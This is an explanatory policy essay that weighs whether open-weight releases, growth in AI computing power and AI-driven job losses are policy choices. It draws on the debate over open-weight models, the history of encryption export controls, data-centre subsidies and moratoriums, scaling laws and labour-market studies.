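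Openness does have benefits. Customers who download a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, goes out of business or gets an order from its government. Anthropic's customers had no such protection when it suspended Fable 5. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings, which companies rarely allow with closed models. The signatories add that attackers can break into closed models too, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

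Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban, partly because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He also rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

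The signatories have a stronger case on software, because defenders can use the same model to find and patch flaws. The benefit still depends on how fast people install the patches. Amodei would leave such questions to tests before each release, which makes particular sense for open weights, since developers can't recall them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he wants a federal agency that could block a model immediately, so his proposal could still stop some releases. Amodei's company sells closed models and would benefit from weaker competition, although he says that has never been his goal.

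The House chairs' report of 20 November focuses on American dependence on Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, were using them for customer service, coding and inventory. According to the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. The report finds that they largely do. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's warning that removing the Chinese models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. These steps would reduce dependence on Chinese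 models, but they wouldn't reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation and might increase it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Barnett and colleagues cite American export controls on encryption as proof that such restrictions fail. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government used to class strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. For ordinary commercial software, they could generally get one only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days on his institute's idle machines. The 128-bit version that Netscape sold in the US had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys.

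In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away, and it was soon on computers abroad. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had broken US export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version and compiled it.

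In 1993 the US government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while federal agencies kept spare keys. The next year, Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that users could defeat the spare-key mechanism. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

Officials then offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal court that source code was speech under the First Amendment. American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a 1999 George Washington University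 survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000.

Barnett and colleagues say efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. That is roughly right for the Clipper chip, but the export rules lasted almost nine years after PGP appeared. Many people used weak encryption for years because companies shipped the exportable version, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make some browsers and websites use it.

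Controls on encryption failed partly because one person could write the software. In 1995 a programmer wrote a well-known encryption method in a few lines of code, short enough to print on a T-shirt. Training a strong AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips, large amounts of data and a skilled team, so a government can easily find the companies that do it and give them orders. Most of the strong foreign open models also come from companies under one government, whereas foreign encryption software came from 35 countries.

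However, model weights, like encryption software, can't be recalled once they are published. Investigating Zimmermann didn't remove PGP from the internet, and no investigation could remove Kimi K3. Companies that profit from openness are lobbying again. An American law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge, though a court might not treat trillions of numbers that nobody can read as speech. Governments might have a stronger reason to persist in restricting models, because wide access to encryption mainly protected its users, while wide access to a model that can design a virus endangers other people.

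### What if one country stopped alone?

Leakage depends on who else would publish and how soon. For illustration, suppose Chinese companies publish an open model with a given capability 5 months after the first closed model has it, American companies after 12 months, and companies elsewhere after 24. Only the 5-month figure has much evidence behind it. The American figure reflects the House chairs' finding that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative, but 12 months is a guess.

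| Who stops publishing | When the capability becomes open | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5 months | – |
| United States only | 5 months | None |
| China only | 12 months | 7 months |
| Both | 24 months | 19 months |

An American ban would barely delay open models, because the leading ones are Chinese. A Chinese ban would delay them more. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, a seven-month delay would leave open models handling tasks less than a third as long as they otherwise could. If both governments acted, the delay would be far longer than the sum of the delays from each ban alone, because companies in one country could no longer fill the gap left by companies in the other.

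The real delays would probably be shorter. American companies would have more reason to publish weights if Chinese ones stopped, and employees or hackers could leak closed weights. In the summer of 2026, use of Chinese models rose on the marketplace OpenRouter while Washington was delaying American releases. But Axios links that rise to customers trying to cut costs, so it shows little about how Washington's delays affected demand.

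### Two verdicts

No law can remove every copy of weights that are already public, but laws can change which businesses use them and who rents out the chips to run them.

Publication of the next frontier-level open model is a *joint choice*. Any company can keep its own weights private, and the United States and China can each stop their own companies from releasing theirs, but strong open models will keep appearing unless both governments act, and eventually others too. An agreement limited to the most dangerous capabilities is more plausible than a general ban. Amodei thinks China might join in testing models for biological weapons risks because it also wants to prevent such weapons, and Beijing's proposal on malicious code shows that it worries about some of the same uses.

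Even a successful agreement would mostly delay the open release of any particular capability. Training gets cheaper as methods improve, so hundreds of companies may later be able to train what only a few can train this year. The agreement would have to cover more and more companies to keep the same capability from being released. Defenders would also need to use the extra time well.

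## Does AI computing power have to keep growing?

Better methods may eventually let hundreds of companies train strong models, but the leading companies are still buying several times more compute every year. People who expect this to continue usually point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more compute for training. Researchers have confirmed this pattern many times, but it doesn't determine who will pay for the compute. That depends on lenders, tax codes, electricity prices and building permits.

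### What scaling laws measure

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model practises predicting the next word fragment in a huge collection of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and nine colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell in a regular way as training compute rose:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

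L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. Ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. A small cut can still be valuable, since models have gained abilities such as arithmetic and programming as their loss fell.

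The results also depend on how well developers use the compute. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion trained with about the same compute.

The formula relates loss to compute and has no term for price, profit or law, so it doesn't determine whether companies will keep using more compute. Aircraft engineers in the 1960s could calculate the fuel needed to fly at twice the speed of sound, but most airlines still chose slower planes.

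### How fast is compute growing?

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

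Spending can't grow this fast for long. If Anthropic's spending rose fourfold every year from its current rate of about $40 billion, it would pass $160 trillion in six years, more than the world now produces in a year. The claim that compute will keep growing is plausible only if growth slows, and governments and investors can influence how soon and how much it does.

### What pays for the growth

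Most of the money for AI computing power is private. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their capital spending from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, mostly out of their own profits. But governments help in several ways.

| Support | Size | Legal basis | Who could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leases and private credit | $27 billion for one Meta site | Private contracts | Lenders, companies, financial regulators |
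| State sales-tax exemptions | About $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas in fiscal 2025 | State tax codes | State legislatures |
| Grid costs shared with other customers | $9.3 billion in one region for 2025–26 | Tariffs under the Federal Power Act | Federal energy regulators |
| Faster permits and federal land | Projects above $500 million or 100 megawatts | Executive order of July 2025 | The president |
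| Subsidies for chip factories | $39 billion in grants, plus a 35 percent tax credit | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, amended in 2025 | Congress |
| European "gigafactories" | €20 billion at the launch in 2025 | EU supercomputing regulation, amended in 2026 | EU governments |

The Meta site is a data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta formed a venture to build it with funds run by the investment company Blue Owl, which own 80 percent. Meta rents the site on a renewable lease of only four years, so to reassure lenders it promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves within 16 years and the site is worth less than expected. This lets Meta build with outside investors' money and keep most of the debt off its balance sheet. Accounting standards and the rules on what insurers and pension funds can own therefore affect how much compute companies build.

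More than 30 states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. At a rate of 6 percent, a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $600 million, and it saves again when it replaces them. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment by exempted companies wouldn't have come to the state without the exemption. That mostly shows that exemptions affect where companies build, because they could get a similar deal elsewhere. A lot of the building would move if a single state repealed its exemption. Repeal by every state would make servers several percent more expensive, which would put off some buyers but not stop a boom. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill. Federal law also lets companies deduct the cost of equipment in the first year.

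Electricity pricing matters more, because data centres can't run without a grid connection or their own power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available at peak times and spreads the cost over everyone's bills. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people.

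In July 2025 Ohio regulators ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had asked for, whether they used it or not, for up to 12 years. Within months, the rule cut apparent demand, as measured by the utility's list of proposed data centres, from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places and build in one.

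Power is also the main limit on building elsewhere. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* says that roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects still lack a power supply, while 183 gigawatts are covered by signed agreements with utilities. Buyers of the transformers that connect power plants to the grid wait more than three years on average. The research firm SynMax expects companies to complete a little over 20 gigawatts in 2027, although other forecasts are in the high 30s.

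The federal government has tried to shorten the wait. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The next president could cancel the order in a day, but any data centres already built under it would remain.

Chip subsidies work more slowly. The CHIPS and Science Act aims to bring factories to the United States, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, received $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. TSMC would have built factories somewhere without the money, so the grants probably affected where companies make chips more than how many.

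Europe's subsidies are closer to a pure policy choice, because private companies there have built far less. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and the plan has since grown. Governments pay part of the cost and private investors are supposed to pay the rest.

The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* uses this kind of evidence to argue against the complaint that law lags behind technology. It compares AI to a horse that governments bred and now describe as a runaway. One of its examples is the $140 million that the US National Science Foundation gave seven AI research institutes in 2023. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about a day and a half. The essay is right that governments have promoted AI for years, but public money is too small to explain most of the current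 growth. Private companies would still build a lot without it, as long as customers and investors kept paying. Governments have more influence through permission to build data centers and connect them to the grid, which companies can't easily replace with money.

### Local and state limits

Opposition was already affecting projects before any state acted. In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, and found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. The groups usually complained about electricity bills, water, noise and property values, and few were trying to slow AI.

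Local limits on data centre construction spread quickly in 2026. Seattle's council voted unanimously in June to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In one week of September, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban and eight other places approved new moratoriums, according to the weekly tracker *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026).

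New York became the first state to impose a pause. Jackson and Bernard (2026) explain in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* that Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July stops permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes permanent rules. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stricter terms was on its way to Hochul in early December.

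Texas is a more important test because developers want to build so much there. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to join the state's grid and halted approvals until it was complete (Cobler and Martinez, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). About 300 large data centres faced delays, but the pause didn't cover many other projects (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, with an election approaching, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

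The Texas pause may be weaker than it sounds. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed (Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*), but the state's environmental agency told the Texas Tribune that it was complying with the order (Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

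So far the limits have delayed few projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project review that the research firm SemiAnalysis did in October. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. That is 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. Most moratoriums didn't apply to the site or the permit in question, or came too late.

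The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out the Texas environmental pause, and it can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. The number of these may be growing. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida restricting data centres before any developer has arrived. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited a different count, by the firm Sightline, of only nine cancelled projects. More than a quarter of the 110 due to open in 2025 were late, though for many reasons. SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) also disputes a popular claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 was delayed or cancelled. It traces the claim to news outlets that overstated a Bloomberg article about Chinese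 electrical parts.

Some developers respond to local opposition by going elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another one nearby. That August, Tucson's council refused to annex land for a large project, but the developer continued outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water. However, Google withdrew its plan for a site in Indianapolis that September.

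Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and resumed in 2022 with strict efficiency conditions. Developers went to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had almost no large data centres in 2021 and more than a gigawatt built or planned three years later. Singapore saved its own electricity, but the region's compute kept growing. A US state that acts alone should expect the same result, because companies can train a model far from the people who use it.

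### Moore's law

The chip industry has an older "law" that people also treated as inevitable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. He was nearly right for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, or about one doubling every two years.

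The chip industry worked hard to keep Moore's law true. Making a smaller transistor takes new lenses, chemicals and measuring tools from dozens of suppliers, and none of them wants to finish years before the others. From the early 1990s American companies published a shared roadmap, which later became international, setting out what each part of the industry needed to achieve and by when. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too, so the forecast helped bring about the progress it predicted.

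Public money also helped. In 1987, when Japanese companies were taking over the memory-chip market, American chipmakers founded a research consortium called Sematech. The Pentagon paid roughly half of Sematech's budget, about $100 million a year, until 1996. National laboratories did much of the early work on printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, a method now used to make all the most advanced chips.

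Keeping up the pace became more and more expensive. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If companies had kept research spending constant, progress would have slowed a lot.

Physics still set limits. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could also run faster without overheating, but then heat stopped the rise in clock speeds, and no roadmap has restarted it. The industry published its last international roadmap in 2016, after miniaturisation had slowed. Scaling laws for AI are similar in that people have to pay for each step. But AI companies have no shared schedule and follow each other's spending instead, so they could all slow down quite suddenly if a few large investors changed their minds.

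### Do better algorithms matter more?

A limit on compute might achieve little if developers can get the same results from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much methods contribute. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

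The constant k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family used the same methods and differed mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year for the best models of each period. Matching last year's capability therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

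The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for a little over half of the improvement. The remaining 0.25 units would take about 4.5 times more compute each year, which is close to the increase companies were making. On these figures, progress would have continued at just over half the speed if training compute had stopped growing.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give efficiency gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50, so better methods could account for almost none of the progress or nearly all of it. An online analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a still higher figure. A commenter objected that this result depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for weak methods, so later models easily looked efficient by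 comparison.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI, which had released its own losses and suggested basing limits on them. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.225.

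Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. He concluded that most recent gains have come from better algorithms, and that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

Under the 2020 formula, cutting the loss from 0.279 to 0.237 with compute alone would take roughly 26 times as much compute ((0.279/0.237)²⁰). Anthropic hasn't said how much it used for Fable 5.2. Another user pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that "most" models could leave out the largest ones, so the company's best models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

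Gains after pretraining have little to do with loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which also uses compute that Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure includes.

Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it plans to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that it gets more out of its chips than its rivals do. It was also arguing against OpenAI's choice of yardstick. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish used the same figures to support a stricter rule. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he wants the threshold for regulating large developers cut from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which he expects to affect Anthropic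 more than most. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and Anthropic's fourfold increase in chip spending supports that view.

### What could a limit on compute slow?

A cap on single training runs would probably slow the leaders least. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models its safety rules cover, and McCandlish said that relying on this figure alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. This worried backslashN because proposals for international agreements often rely on inspectors watching the large clusters. An agreement would regularly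 need to lower its threshold and cover more data centres.

A cap on a company's total compute would do more, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and its research compute also grows fourfold, progress is four times as fast. If the compute stays fixed instead, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Halving the compute with the same staff would slow progress by about 27 percent. The exponents are guesses, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

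Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, better methods come from investment in compute, so growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. If that length now doubles every four months, halving compute's growth rate would eventually increase the doubling time to eight months. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up their own development through better software alone, so it can't show how a compute limit would perform if they did, which is when a limit would be least effective.

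Frontier companies could also increase their computing power for a while without any new data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used under half. If construction stopped and OpenAI outbid other users until it had half the total, its compute would rise about fourfold, equal to a little over a year's growth at its recent rate.

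Limits on compute would most directly restrict how widely companies can use AI, since every answer to a customer and every running agent uses chips. They would not restrict existing models that can run on modest hardware.

### Money already committed

Some of the spending commitments that make growth in AI computing power look settled appear to have been plans or options. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, though the two figures cover different periods.

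Past spending mainly locks in the computing power that companies already have. Companies will keep using a finished data centre as long as it can earn more than its running costs. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but companies usually write off chips over five or six years, so total computing power stops growing unless somebody keeps buying more.

An example shows how soon flat spending on chips would slow the growth of computing power. Suppose the industry buys chips worth 1 unit of compute in the first year, 3 in the second and 9 in the third, and every chip lasts five years. The stock is then 13. If purchases stay at 9 a year, the stock rises to 22, 31, 39 and 45, then stops growing. Its growth rate falls from more than threefold a year to 1.7 times in the first year of flat spending. Better chips would add some growth, since the same money would buy more compute each year.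 Most of this slowdown would happen without anyone breaking a contract or closing a data centre.

The political lock-in may be stronger. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres supplied as much as 31 percent of one locality's revenue. A council that pays for schools with that money will resist limits, as will funds that lent money for buildings with few other uses. If investors lost confidence, governments might face pressure to rescue the projects, and a rescue would be a new decision to keep compute growing.

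### How much of the growth is a choice?

There is a strong case that growth in computing power is inevitable as long as the rules stay the same. More compute still produces better models, customers pay for them, and any company that stops buying chips while its rivals continue risks falling behind. Ending every subsidy in the table would remove only part of the growth, and local bans have so far delayed about 2 gigawatts.

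The pace of growth is nevertheless a *single-actor choice* for the US government, at least for several years. Most of the largest buyers are American companies, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States. Congress could cap new grid connections for data centres or tax large purchases of chips. Some construction would move to places like Johor or the Gulf, but American export controls also cover the chips there. Slowing growth would have large downsides, because companies would lose revenue, investors would lose money, and people would wait longer for any benefits of the extra compute.

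A lasting worldwide limit on computing power is a choice that countries would have to make together. China is building its own chip industry, and it would have less reason to limit its computing power if only the United States did so. Even under a successful limit, AI would keep improving through better methods, at a speed that nobody can yet estimate well.

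## Does AI have to displace workers?

More computing power lets companies run more AI, but the amount of AI in use doesn't determine how many people lose work, because AI can either replace workers in a task (automation) or make them better at it (augmentation). The scale of job losses also matters. Senator Sanders's figure of 100 million jobs would be well over half of all American employment, while a loss of one million would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover.

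### How automation affects pay and jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming in the 1950s, also bring work back to people (the reinstatement effect).

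In the simplest version, every task takes an equal share of spending, so:

wage bill = output × share of tasks that people do

Suppose people do 60 of the 100 tasks in an economy that produces $1,000, and machines then take over six of those 60. Output rises by roughly the newly automated share of all tasks times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their old cost to their new cost. If machines do the six tasks 30 percent more cheaply, output rises by 0.06 × ln(1/0.7), or about 2 percent. If they do them 90 percent more cheaply, it rises by 0.06 × ln(10), or about 15 percent once compounded.

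| | Tasks people do | Output | Wage bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | $1,000 | $600 |
| Six tasks automated, 30 percent cheaper | 54 | $1,022 | $552 |
| Six tasks automated, 90 percent cheaper | 54 | $1,148 | $620 |
| 30 percent cheaper, and three new tasks for people | 57 | $1,022 | $582 |

Workers as a group do worse with the mediocre machine than with the brilliant one. The mediocre machine replaces people in just as many tasks but leaves customers barely richer, so they buy little more of what people still make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". With the 30 percent saving, people would need nearly five new tasks to get back to $600. The table can't show how many people have jobs, because the same wage bill could cover a few well-paid jobs or many badly paid ones.

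Which row an economy ends up in depends on labor costs, competition and policy, not just on the technology. A machine that does a task for $35 saves 30 percent where a worker costs $50, and nothing where a worker costs $35. Payroll taxes and minimum wages affect what a worker costs. A monopolist may keep the saving instead of cutting prices, which weakens the productivity effect. New tasks depend on training, research budgets and licensing rules, such as those on whether a nurse may prescribe with an AI system's help.

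Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, sort technological change into five kinds and argue that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Even a tool that helps a novice perform like an expert can lower the expert's pay. They think companies invest too little in AI that creates new work, partly because past investment and fashion favour automation.

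There is no guarantee from history that new tasks will keep up with automation either. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced American labour demand by a little under half a percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, the loss from automation grew to about 0.7 percent a year, while the gain from new tasks fell to about 0.35 percent. The claim that technology has always created enough jobs mostly fits the earlier period.

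### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest warning comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

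Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. Employment fell most in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper.

These changes do not amount to mass displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and it grew 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The 11 percent fall among young workers equals less than 0.7 percent of jobs in the sample, because 22- to 25-year-olds hold under a tenth of them.

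Economists disagree more about whether AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only weakly significant. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may be hurting them because they have the kind of skills people learn from books. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since extended with data to mid-2026), which uses a different method, reports no sign that exposed occupations were shedding young workers before generative AI, and finds the largest falls in periods ending in 2026.

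Official statistics show a similar decline, but they also show comparable declines around earlier recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured how much employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44. The result is a relative fall of about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for 2008–09, both before generative AI chatbots were available. A second official source, a household survey, gives about 12 percent or only 2 percent, depending on the weighting.

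In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly. That is consistent with AI replacing beginners, although Meng and Chen couldn't rule out higher interest rates as a cause.

A better test compares companies that use AI with companies that don't, which Danish records make possible. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to tax records of pay and hours. By December 2024, chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. But about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools said they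 had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a gloomier result. It compared employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 with each company's own trend from 2021 and 2022. Relative to companies that didn't use AI, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. In exposed occupations, it was 25 percent below. The gap came from reduced hiring, and wages didn't change.

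A longer study period can't fully explain the difference, since the adopters were already falling behind at about the time Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect. The two groups probably measured different employers. Humlum and Vestergaard counted workplaces that encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues counted any company that reported using AI. The whole decline Bonin and colleagues found was in companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Neither group could assign AI to companies at random, so a company that already planned to stay small may also have been keen to buy it.

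Companies elsewhere have also shifted away from beginners, with less sign of an overall loss of jobs. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that French employers have cut permanent hires of young people most in occupations exposed to AI, but have also ended fewer contracts. Total employment at heavy users of AI is about the same as at other companies. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 154 million employment records from 41 countries to study foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI. The share of junior staff fell at these branches mainly because they took on more senior people, so the junior share can fall even when a company is growing.

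A company that hires less doesn't necessarily leave anyone unemployed. A governor of the Danish central bank suggested that people whom AI adopters would have hired had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). In the United States, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Some executives had predicted a jump that summer. The jobs people find instead may pay less or teach them less, which an unemployment rate doesn't capture.

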